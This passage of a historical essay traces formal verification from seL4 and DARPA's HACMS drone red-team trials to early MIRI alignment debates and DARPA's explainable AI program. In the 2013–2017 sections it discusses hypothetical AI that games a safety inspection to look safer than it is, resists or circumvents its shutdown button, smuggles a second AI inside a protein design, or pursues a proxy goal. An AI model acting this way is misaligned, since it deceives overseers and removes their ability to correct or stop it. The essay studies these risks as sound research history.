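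Klein and colleagues accepted that a cynic could rightly say the code now had precisely the same bugs as the specification, but the specification was a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about. The team later used it to prove integrity, the property that no program can change data it has no permission to change. This took only about seven person-months, because the team could prove integrity for the specification and use the refinement theorem to extend the result to the code. Buyers want integrity, so the proof was also a reason to think the specification was good.

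The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code worked. By 2014 the team no longer had to assume that the compiler worked, because a further proof covered the machine code that the processor runs.

### The HACMS experiment

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, call two results from outside DARPA crucial to its decision to fund High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One was seL4, developed at an institute funded by the Australian government. The other was CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, which Xavier Leroy had built at the French institute INRIA. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards all managed HACMS, so they had a stake in its success.

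Vehicles were an obvious target by then. In 2011 researchers showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching the car. One method was a song that played normally on a computer but ran their own code on the car's CD player. The car's internal networks were all connected, so the researchers could reach the brakes from the CD player.

AFCEA reported that HACMS began in August 2012 and had three 18-month phases. Its researchers assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. Fisher and colleagues concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once. They also assumed that the hardware was correct, to limit the work. An "air team" led by Rockwell Collins developed its methods on a hobby quadcopter that every researcher could examine. Boeing engineers then applied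 them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Other researchers worked on ground vehicles.

A red team of professional attackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the air team's own account, reports that the red team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

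In Phase 1 the air team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a new language without the features of C that attackers most often exploit. They then proved three properties of the whole system:

- The quadcopter is memory-safe, so an attacker cannot send an overlong message that spills into neighboring memory and overwrites what is there.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
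- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually take effect at the motor controller.

The words "that reaches the quadcopter" matter, because an enemy who jams the radio can stop messages from arriving.

The team gave each component a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return, so they did not have to reason about all the code at once. A tool called AGREE then checked that the system would behave as required if every component met its contract. A second tool, Resolute, generated assurance cases from the same model of the design and updated them when engineers changed the design. For example, to support the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station, the team needed one argument about the encryption and another about the route from the decryption component to the controls.

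After 16 months, the red team received the rebuilt quadcopter, along with its source code and design documents. They had six weeks to attack it and could not break in. The new version did almost everything the original did, though its GPS navigation was only about 80 percent complete.

Phase 2 dealt with software in real aircraft that nobody is going to rewrite. The air team added a second computer to the quadcopter, as on the helicopter, to handle communications and flight plans. It ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. The other held Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images. This time the red team also got root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there with an administrator's powers. After six weeks they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the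 operation of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying.

The seL4 theorems predict this result. They hold whatever a program does with the memory it can reach, so they cover malicious code as well as buggy code. But the partitions still have to exchange some messages, so an attacker who controls the camera software can send false data through the permitted channel. The receiving software has to check that data.

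*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, explains how Boeing's engineers moved the helicopter to the new design. They first put the existing mission software, including Linux, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because an intruder could still reach all of that software. They then split the software into partitions with narrow channels between them and rewrote the critical parts. The camera software stayed on Linux. The flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, because its only contact with the outside world was through the mission computer. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

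In Phase 3 the researchers added a runtime monitor, a simpler, trusted component that watches a complex one during operation and can override it. It kept the aircraft inside a set area even if other software directed it out. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, attackers used an infected USB device, and also used camera software to try to send the helicopter into a simulated no-fly zone. They damaged some subsystems but could not affect the flight's safety. These attacks went beyond the original threat model, since someone had to plug in the device.

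### What the attacks tested

The HACMS results are stronger evidence of security than a tiger team's failure to break in, which Anderson's panel had concluded in 1972 leaves a system's security unknown. The HACMS attackers had shown their competence by easily breaking into the original versions. They had the source code, attended design meetings and, in Phase 2, began with a foothold that a real attacker would first have to gain. Proofs also ruled out whole classes of attack, so the red team was mainly looking for a false assumption or a gap between the proofs. The seL4 team valued the root-access test partly because it could expose assumptions they had missed.

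The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, and ordinary encryption would have stopped that kind of hijacking without any proofs. The rebuild added encryption, a safer language, a new architecture and proofs at the same time. Phase 2 is better evidence for proof because the seL4 theorems are specifically about containing a hostile program.

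The theorems did not cover several kinds of attack. The air team assumed that an authorized user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so an attacker who steals a user's identity can do the same. They also assumed strong encryption and did not guarantee that messages would get through jamming. The kernel's proof of confidentiality covers covert channels that use the kernel's own storage, but not those that depend on timing. The final step, from theorems about the kernel and its configuration to the security of the whole aircraft, was still an informal argument.

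Some public statements left these limits out. In McKenna's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins said "We have proofs of correctness" that the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". In its paper, his team claimed provable security only against "many classes" of attack, and the red team's final report described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA adds in its case study, *HACMS*, that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked", even in a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. That record is encouraging, but its strength as evidence depends on who has tried to hack the system.

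A proof's guarantee can fail if one of its assumptions is false, as had already happened with the CompCert compiler. Random tests found no bugs in its proven middle stages but did find some elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues trace those bugs to the front end, which had no proof at the time, and to the hardware model, both of which the theorem assumed were correct. The developers have since fixed and verified the front end.

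### Choosing what to verify

The first lesson Fisher and colleagues drew was to avoid verifying existing code. Someone who starts with a finished program has to work out from the code and its documentation what it was supposed to do. Programmers who know they will need a proof can choose a design that is easier to prove correct. The seL4 team did this by keeping interrupts mostly switched off inside the kernel, which left fewer possible orders of events to consider.

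Fisher and colleagues also advised verifying only the small parts that can protect the rest, such as a kernel, and isolating untrusted code. At seL4's $362 per line, verifying the 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would have cost about $31 million, not counting the flight computer. Even among small programs, the effort varies a good deal. CompCert took three person-years, far less than seL4, though both are of production quality. They suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler's specification is short, because the output only has to mean the same as the input, whereas nobody can describe a correct kernel concisely. A compiler also works in separate passes that can be proved separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

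They also advised removing the obvious bugs by testing before attempting a proof, and automating as much as possible. They did not expect most software to get a full proof. Facebook's Infer tool could check a programmer's change in under ten minutes, but it established only that certain kinds of error were absent. A 2006 study had estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

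Isolation works only for properties that the architecture can enforce. The seL4 team expects diminishing returns from isolation when security depends on the behavior of many large components. HACMS protected the aircraft from its vision program, but nobody proved that the program recognized anything correctly. The alignment researchers who were citing HACMS by 2015 would need assurance about software like the vision program.

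### Military use since 2017

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, so that contractors would have to learn to produce them. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher credits HACMS with prompting a clause in a 2018 defense act that required the Pentagon to study the program's methods. DARPA later funded successors, including PROVERS, which it announced in 2023 in *Show Us the Proof*, citing HACMS as the precedent. By April 2025, DARPA listed ten related programs in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, but it still wrote that "broad adoption is needed".

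The Pentagon's own figures look more favorable than an outside review's findings. In his May talk *Provable Security* (2026), Forrest Shull, who is responsible for software at the Pentagon's research and engineering office, counted more than 20 successful transitions to acquisition programs. He also mentioned a 2025 assessment that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in one purchase that used formal methods, but he did not quantify these benefits in his slides.

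The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of military software requested by DARPA, was less optimistic. Its committee considered formal verification mature enough for critical components and reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had used it with great success. But the use of formal verification in Defense Department systems "was not visible to the committee", which thought there might be some in classified settings. The two accounts may be compatible, because a "transition" can mean that a military service has taken over a tool for further development without running verified code in a weapon.

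DARPA is now repeating the HACMS experiment on aircraft in service, with more attention to the resources required. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) names the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, as the first. A red team attacks the system, engineers retrofit it with formal methods, and a red team attacks again. Each project lasts about 24 months and is meant to record the money, time and expertise that the retrofit takes. Testing alone can take 12 to 18 months in a typical upgrade of an older weapon, and DARPA hopes to shorten this by checking more of the software while engineers are still writing it. Some newer tools can build models directly from old source code, so the advice against verifying existing code may hold less firmly than it did in 2017. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes smaller, 18-month projects that follow the same plan and pay tool developers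 to work with defense contractors.

At the launch in June 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that formal methods reduce costs but that the department had "not fully harnessed this potential" (Lopez, 2025, *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DOD Cybersecurity*). The Senate Armed Services Committee has since directed the department to produce a strategy for putting DARPA's research into production. Shull's draft answer is a five-level scale. At the lowest level, a contractor supplies an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture; at the third, a certificate of memory safety; and at the fifth, a full specification with proofs of security against a defined threat. Like the Orange Book, the scale gives buyers a single ranking, but a program can start with the cheap levels and move up. In May 2026, Shull was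 still asking industry how the government would know whether such an upgrade had worked.

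## Early alignment researchers study high-assurance software, 2013 to 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to work out how to build "friendly AI", meaning AI that surpasses people and still acts in their interest. In early 2013 MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, decided that the institute should concentrate on technical research, and he looked for people who already knew how to build software that must not fail.

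Muehlhauser found several of his interviewees in defense research, so contact between alignment and defense researchers is documented, not just inferred from a shared vocabulary. On January 10, 2014, MIRI posted a conversation with Kathleen Fisher, who then managed DARPA's HACMS program. Over the next few months Muehlhauser interviewed Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof; Benjamin Pierce, who worked on DARPA's SAFE program; and Roger Schell, who helped write the Orange Book. Other interviews in the series, including *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014) and *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), were with researchers who had ties to NASA.

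### What the engineers told MIRI

In the MIRI essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Muehlhauser had explained his main worry, that AI's most powerful methods, including neural networks, were also among the hardest to understand. In a program built from logical rules, by contrast, each rule has a precise meaning, and engineers can sometimes prove properties of the whole program.

Muehlhauser suggested investing more in readable methods and in tools for interpreting less readable ones. He also gave reasons to doubt his own summary. Two hundred logical rules might be easier to follow than a Bayes net (a network of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether 100,000 rules would be easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. An engineer can at least query a Bayes net for the probability it assigns to a given claim.

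Muehlhauser asked Klein about scale, and Klein answered that large systems stay understandable if their designers hide detail behind clean boundaries, as the London Underground map does for passengers. His example was a device with a log that other components must never alter. It is far easier to prove the correctness of a small filter that sits in front of the file system and blocks such changes than to prove that every component with access to the files leaves the log alone.

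Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, gave a related answer in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. He expected high-level rules to stay readable as their number grew, but he did not expect proofs about them to stay feasible. He therefore wanted to verify only the part of a robot that makes the important decisions, and to keep that part small. Opaque components could handle vision and steering and propose plans, and the verified part would choose among the plans. This resembles the HACMS advice to verify a small piece that protects the rest. But the verified part receives only the plans and descriptions that the opaque components send it, so a proof about its choices does not establish that those descriptions are true.

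Muehlhauser also asked Klein about robots that meet events nobody modeled in advance. Klein suggested a runtime monitor of the kind HACMS researchers were studying. He said a self-driving car needs to detect an object in the road but does not need to identify it as an animal or a child. Systems that do their own reasoning, he said, might be made safe if someone could show that the reasoning was sound and explore where it led in expected situations. But if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". Klein said people would have to deal with such a system more as they would with a person than with a machine.

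Klein's remark is easy to read too broadly. His kernel, seL4, safely runs programs whose behavior nobody has predicted, because the theorems about it hold whatever a program does. Unpredictable behavior rules out a proof only when nobody can state and enforce a limit on it. Such a limit is easy to state for a program confined to its own memory, but hard to state for an AI that gives advice to a government.

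Pierce had met the limits of proof while working on SAFE, part of a DARPA program. SAFE was designing new software together with new hardware that tags each piece of data and checks the tags at every instruction. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014), he told Muehlhauser that his team had hoped to verify the operating system's code in the style of seL4. The code was too big and changed too fast for a small team, so they proved theorems about simplified models of the key features and tested larger parts with random inputs. When Muehlhauser asked for a gut estimate of how much this helped, Pierce gave a well-engineered but unverified system a 1, a fully verified operating system an 8, and a finished version of SAFE perhaps a 4. He stopped at 8 because every proof rests on assumptions, and an attacker with physical access can use a hair dryer to make the hardware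 misbehave.

Muehlhauser then relayed a skeptic's objection that most security holes come from dangers nobody thought to put in the specification. Pierce agreed that verification cannot remove those holes, but he still thought verification was valuable because writing a specification forces somebody to think about what the system should do.

Pierce thought it extremely difficult to build a system for performance first and add high assurance later. Before he and his colleagues wrote Unison, a program that keeps two sets of files in step, they specified that every file must end up either synchronized or untouched. The rule had to hold at every moment, because a user could kill the program or the network could fail at any time. They had to add careful extra steps throughout the code, and Pierce thought that finding all those places afterwards would have been nearly impossible. He also polled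 some friends in the field. Most said that nobody can make a complex system really secure after the fact, though a few named possible exceptions, such as the web server Apache.

From Schell, Muehlhauser wanted precedents for MIRI's own situation, in which researchers prepare for a danger that may be decades away. His best candidate was research on covert channels, which computer scientists had analyzed long before anyone caught an attacker using one. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Schell agreed, and traced the work back to the Air Force's problem of sharing one machine among users with different clearances. But he did not expect many more examples because, he said, executives earn little from investments that take decades to pay off, and the US government lost its sense of urgency when the Cold War ended. He added that even the few cases he knew were not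 notable for delivering results in time to meet the challenge.

MIRI later cited the interview as a source of "success cases", but Schell's account of the decades since the Orange Book was mostly a complaint. The problems he considered unsolved in 2014 had hardly changed since the 1980s, and he blamed the lack of funding on people with reasons not to want high assurance. He said that security companies earn billions from flawed products, intelligence agencies exploit the flaws, and some researchers had opposed the Orange Book because a settled standard dampened interest in research. Schell was not a neutral witness, since he had spent years selling high-assurance products. Still, his testimony suggests that early research is not enough if nobody wants to use the results.

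### The October 2013 argument over testing

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, contains an unusually full argument about whether testing could ever justify trust in an AI smarter than its makers.

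Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them "to do what the guarantee actually says". After a thousand successful draws from a barrel, he would put the chance of failure on the next draw below one in a thousand, provided the draws are independent and the barrel stays the same. With a flat prior, the formula T/(T + t) for failure-free testing implies a chance of failure of 1 − 1000/1001, which is also just under one in a thousand.

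He did not think a superintelligence's actions would be further draws from the same barrel. A developer might test an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then use it once in the world, or test it while it is weak and use it when it is strong. He imagined an AI that has made people happy in every trial. Its real goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can do so only by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with smiley faces instead. Its goal has not changed, but the programmers did not know what it was because they had only a record of good behavior.

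Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He and Amodei objected that it would need a detailed model of what pleases people to make them smile, which fits badly with such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well but had no reason to care about it. That answers the objection about knowledge, but Steinhardt had a better one. He argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that worked only under its test conditions would fail long before it became dangerous, and engineers would have to make it robust just to get it working. Yudkowsky conceded that these small changes and the shift to superintelligence were fundamentally similar problems, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever". But he expected that shift to change many things for the first time, and practice on the earlier changes might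 not cover them.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt then argued about whether values are more fragile than beliefs. Yudkowsky said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. He argued that an AI that thinks things fall upward will soon fail at whatever it is doing, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. But if a tenth of its values are wrong, nothing it observes will reveal the error. Steinhardt proposed that an AI could learn its values from evidence, as a program can infer what a driver wants from how they drive, in which case a fault in learning might damage both beliefs and values. He also expected an AI to form a concept of what people really want, if only to predict them. He granted that nothing would automatically make the AI act on this concept, so the disagreement was smaller than it first appeared.

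Amodei hoped that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail for ordinary reasons first, because safety and competence might go together. Yudkowsky thought that safety requires competence, but that a competent AI can still be unsafe.

Self-modification was a separate worry because each time an AI rewrites the code that governs its decisions, an error could permanently alter its purpose, and the risk accumulates. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error. The chance of surviving a thousand rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and after 5,000 it is below 1 percent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like proof at the AI's core, so that each rewrite would not add to the risk. He expected the theorems to cover the AI's probabilistic reasoning about the outside world, not the world itself.

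Steinhardt doubted that a mind needs such a delicate core. The brain has no small central part that makes all the decisions, and it keeps working after losing pieces. Yudkowsky replied that people hardly modify themselves at all, so the brain's toughness is weak evidence about systems that do. Steinhardt thought self-modification was one of several useful ways to look at AI, and nobody present could show that future systems would improve mainly by editing their own code.

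Everyone agreed that predicting a general AI would be much harder than predicting a Mars rover. Amodei saw two possible responses. They could try harder for formal guarantees, or conclude that these were out of reach and think in statistical terms. Steinhardt leaned toward statistics. Muehlhauser noted that rover engineers do both, proving some properties, testing others and duplicating hardware. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a rover works in an extremely restricted environment. "Space is really nice," he said, "because there's not that much stuff." This was an early objection to using aerospace assurance as a model for AI.

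They also disagreed about how early in a project safety has to begin. Yudkowsky thought a safe design could allow almost any method in some parts of a system, but that nobody could add a safe design to an AI built without one. Amodei asked whether this applied to every module, including, for example, a statistically trained vision system that Google might release and nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it, provided that it only recognized things and did not set policies or rewrite the system. His demand for rigor therefore covered only the parts that choose actions and approve changes.

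Steinhardt described a sliding scale in which the more safety research people do, the later in a project they can apply it. Building safety in from the start needs the least research but the most persuasion, because somebody has to convince the builders. Pierce's experience with Unison supports Yudkowsky here, but it concerned a program whose developers could say exactly what it should do. Karnofsky objected to the timing. He agreed that the problem might be almost impossibly hard, but he saw that as a reason to wait for better tools, because researchers who could experiment on a working AI would learn more than researchers who had only theory.

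Karnofsky imagined an AI that would work like a map service, proposing steps for a person to accept or refuse. Yudkowsky imagined asking it for a protein design to cure malaria and getting one that also contained the seed of a second AI, labeled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei replied that people could ask the first AI to predict the following years, and its forecasts with and without the hidden part would differ. Yudkowsky answered that this would fail if the AI's designers had barred it from predicting more than a year ahead, as some had proposed for safety, or if the explanation ran to twenty pages.

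By then the argument had narrowed to whether people would be able to see what an AI was doing and why. Yudkowsky said that if friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky was pessimistic because AI researchers find methods that work before they try to understand them, and use them anyway if understanding them proves hard. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since people have to understand a system to some degree to debug it.

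Neither side had experimental evidence, and they were partly imagining different kinds of machines. Yudkowsky said neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, which counts against some of MIRI's assumptions about design. But it does not weaken the argument from changed context, which requires only that a system's makers know its behavior but not its goal. That is more true of large neural networks than of the programs Yudkowsky preferred to discuss.

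### The 2015 research priorities

The 2015 article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark presented these concerns in a form that mainstream computer scientists could endorse. It cites at least six MIRI technical reports and thanks Muehlhauser for his feedback. It also cites seL4, HACMS and SAFE, all of which Muehlhauser had discussed with their developers. He may have suggested these references, but the article had dozens of contributors, and any of them could have known the projects.

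The article divides the computer science of robust AI into four areas, each with near-term and long-term problems. It uses "validity" for what engineers usually call validation.

| Area | What it asks | A near-term task | A long-term difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Running AI on verified software such as seL4 | Proving properties of a system that rewrites itself |
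| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Stating what good behavior is in each use | Learning people's values instead of listing them |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate the system? | Removing low-level flaws, as SAFE tried to do | Containing an AI that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a vehicle back to a human driver | Designing an AI that does not resist being shut down |

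Russell and colleagues proposed that, in the near term, AI be built on verified software of the kind the defense programs had produced. They also proposed verifying the AI's own design where it consists of separate components whose guarantees combine, much as the HACMS air team had combined contracts. They acknowledged that statistical learning theory can guarantee that a trained system will probably be approximately correct, but mostly under unrealistic conditions, and that even then the guarantee can require impossibly many examples.

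A correct verification theorem can still fail its users if the assumptions φ are false or the requirements ψ are badly chosen. Russell and colleagues also noticed that ψ can be harmful only because φ is false. Suppose a delivery drone provably follows its owner's radio beacon, on the assumption that the owner is carrying it. If a thief takes the beacon, the drone meets its requirement by flying to the thief. Yudkowsky's smiling AI fails in the same way. "Produce smiles" is a tolerable requirement while the only way to produce them is to make people happy, but it becomes a terrible one when the AI has other ways. Russell and colleagues included control as a fourth area because of such failures, since they assumed that some systems would be wrong in ways nobody had foreseen.

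Anderson's panel feared that a user with a legitimate account would write a malicious program. The long-term security problem that Russell and colleagues described instead involves a program that might work against its own operators. They suggested designing such a program together with a "container" suited to the program's particular strengths. They cited no defense research for this idea, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

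### Highly reliable agent design

After the interviews, MIRI chose not to take up formal verification. In a 2014 post that cites HACMS, SAFE, Klein and Schell, it distinguished research on verification from research on requirements. Verification research develops tools for showing that complex systems match their specifications, while requirements research involves working out what people would want from a general AI and building simplified mathematical models to find out where current ideas fail. MIRI considered both necessary but mostly pursued requirements research, because there was no established field and few people were working on it. Its agenda, which the Future of Life Institute published as *MIRI's new technical research agenda*, gives the same reason, noting that verification for near-future AI already had significant funding.

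MIRI called its program "highly reliable agent design". Standard mathematical models of a rational agent treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on and as having unlimited time to think. A real AI is part of the world, can reason about itself and may change itself. MIRI looked for puzzles where the standard models fail for these reasons, hoping solutions would show what counts as sound reasoning for such an agent.

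Near the end of the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had tried to state one of these problems together, and their difficulty shows how it differs from ordinary verification. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that runs any algorithm but periodically reads a certain input, and stops within 1,000 operations if the input is a one. He was sure that program verification researchers had solved close variants. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it was a property of the machine running the mind, and he wanted an agent with no reason to get around the button. An agent that wants to stack red blocks will stack fewer if it is switched off, so it has a reason to build a new machine without the button or to put a hand in front of the button.

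By a verification engineer's standards, Steinhardt's program meets a clear specification. Yudkowsky objected that the specification avoided the hard part of the problem by assuming that the agent could not affect whether the input arrives. In the terms of the 2015 article, he was asking what happens when a capable system has a motive to make the assumption φ false.

MIRI's best-known puzzle of this kind concerned trust between an AI and its successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs to know in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is now any claim that an action is safe. The agent must then prove, for each such claim,

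□φ → φ.

Löb's theorem (1955) states that a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. An agent that could prove in advance that all proofs by a successor using the same formal system are correct could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. It can avoid this by giving the successor a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Engineers who update seL4 do not face this problem, because they check each new version of the kernel with tools that are separate from it.

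Yudkowsky valued the "Löbian obstacle" because it was precise enough for mathematicians to start work on. He did not claim that it would stop anyone from building AI, and he told Steinhardt that it might have a simple solution or never arise in a real system. A proof about a kernel can be judged by whether it accomplishes a stated task. This research program is harder to judge, because progress on a deliberately artificial puzzle counts as safety research only if what researchers learn from it applies to real machines.

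Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 article, pressed this point in 2017, when he worked for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he wrote that he had asked MIRI's researchers many times why they thought the work essential, often without getting clearly stated reasons. The best case he could reconstruct was that advanced AI will have an enormous impact, that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough, and that it would be reckless to build it without a basic understanding of how it reasons. Dewey took the concern seriously but thought MIRI's theory was unlikely to apply to the systems people actually build. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the approach, and he thought it more promising to have AI systems learn from people how to reason.

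Dewey and MIRI's other critics had most room to disagree with the middle step in that case. An engineer can build a safe bridge without a complete theory of metals if tests show how the bridge will behave in use and repairs are possible. MIRI expected neither condition to hold for superintelligence, so its case depended on the same claims about changed context that Steinhardt and Amodei had disputed in 2013. MIRI kept to its aim, which its director, Nate Soares, described in *2018 update our new research directions* as resolving "enough fundamental confusions" for humanity to think clearly about AI risks before it was too late.

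By August 2015, Muehlhauser had moved to Open Philanthropy as a research analyst, where he was still asking the defense-style question about the distant future that he had asked Schell. In *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, he asked Eckersley, a security specialist, whether advanced AI might one day require research that seemed unimportant in the near term. Open Philanthropy also asked Steinhardt this question.

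### Is alignment like computer security?

Yudkowsky took research questions from security, and also its habit of trying to break one's own designs. In the 2013 meeting he complained that people proposed designs for friendly AI and never tried to break them. He said that cryptographers invent a method and immediately look for ways to attack it, and he named the security writer Bruce Schneier as the model. Karnofsky thought people rarely criticized their own ideas about friendly AI because they did not yet take the subject seriously, and that they would do so more once it became a proper field. Yudkowsky was using people's failure to think about the problem his way as evidence that few people could solve it, so Amodei asked for examples from outside friendly AI.

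In November 2017 Yudkowsky developed the idea in two dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. He contrasted ordinary paranoids, who block each attack they think of, with people who have the security mindset and try to rely on fewer assumptions. To protect a list of passwords, an ordinary paranoid hides or encrypts the file. Someone with the security mindset stores only a scrambled form of each password, which is enough to check a login but does not reveal the password, so the system depends less on the file staying secret. Yudkowsky argued that AI developers should likewise look for designs whose safety follows from a short, checkable argument, and should distrust designs that have merely survived every objection so far.

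That is close to the reasoning behind the Anderson panel's reference monitor. But Yudkowsky named Schneier, a civilian cryptographer, as his model, so the dialogues do not show that he drew directly on Air Force work.

Machine learning researchers have since questioned whether the comparison with computer security fits. Quintin Pope argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that security is an unusual field because intelligent opponents search for its flaws, and that training a network does not by itself create an opponent. Neural networks also tolerate changes that would break a conventional program, so Pope thought experience with brittle software was a poor guide to how networks fail. On this view, a developer who treats a model as an enemy may reject a method that works well in practice because someone can imagine a way around it.

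The objection is strong against the claim that every small imperfection in a trained system will be fatal. It is weaker for a system that plans, because such a system could itself be the missing opponent. MIRI's 2014 post had described an AI that predicts it will serve its goals better by passing a safety inspection, and so chooses actions that make it look safer than it is. An AI could do this without malice, as long as it could model its inspectors and had a goal that the inspection threatened. A long record of good behavior would not be enough to distinguish it from a safe AI.

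## DARPA's explainable AI program and the turn to mechanistic interpretability, 2015 to 2026

DARPA began funding research on opaque AI to address an everyday problem for intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to put a neural network's recommendation in a report without knowing the grounds for it. Alignment researchers, by contrast, wanted to see inside AI systems in case one behaved well only to pass an inspection.

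### What DARPA counted as success

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote that it would be convenient to measure a model's explainability automatically, but that an explanation is only as good as the help it gives people. Aha worked at the program's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. DARPA's measures therefore called for experiments with human users:

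| Measure | What the evaluator looked for |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | High ratings from users for clarity and usefulness |
| Mental model | Users who can predict what the system will do and name its strengths and weaknesses |
| Task performance | Better decisions by users who see the explanations |
| Trust | Users who rely on the system when they should and not otherwise |
| Correctability (extra credit) | Users who can find and correct the system's errors |

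The plan was to have people do the same task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself.

None of these measures directly tests whether an explanation describes what the network computed. The mental-model measure comes closest, because a user with a false account of the system should eventually predict its behavior wrongly, but only if the test includes cases where the network behaves differently from that account. Satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence because people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, as the program's psychologists warned in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018).

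When DARPA planned the program, the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, seemed to be the hardest to explain. Decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. DARPA funded three strategies for getting around this trade-off:

- **Interpretable models:** methods that learn an explicit structure, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
- **Deep explanation:** changes to a neural network that make its internal features easier to name, or a second network that writes explanations much as captioning software describes photographs.
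- **Model induction:** experiments on any model as a black box, followed by fitting a simpler model to the results.

Gunning and Aha noted that in the captioning approach, the second network could produce explanations without explicitly identifying the features the first network used, so a fluent explanation might have little to do with the cause of the decision.

Eleven teams built systems for one or both challenge areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, an analyst searching a large volume of images and video for events of interest had to decide which of the system's recommendations were false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviewed the past decisions of a simulated drone or a game-playing agent, then decided which future tasks to give it.

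### Did the program fund LIME and Grad-CAM?

DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program did not fund the development of LIME, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists LIME and Grad-CAM, two of the best-known explanation methods, among the techniques it funded. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME in February 2016, six months before DARPA called for proposals. Its acknowledgments list the Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a research center that belonged to a different program co-sponsored by DARPA. Some DARPA money may therefore have helped to produce LIME through that other program.

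*Grad-CAM* appeared in October 2016, seven months before the XAI teams started work, so the program cannot have paid for the first version, though it may have supported later ones. Gunning and Aha cite LIME as an example of the promising research behind their model-induction strategy, so that method influenced the program.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from an email or graying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum g that imitates the model f near the original input, by making this quantity small:

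Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The biggest weights in g mark the words or patches that mattered most to the prediction.

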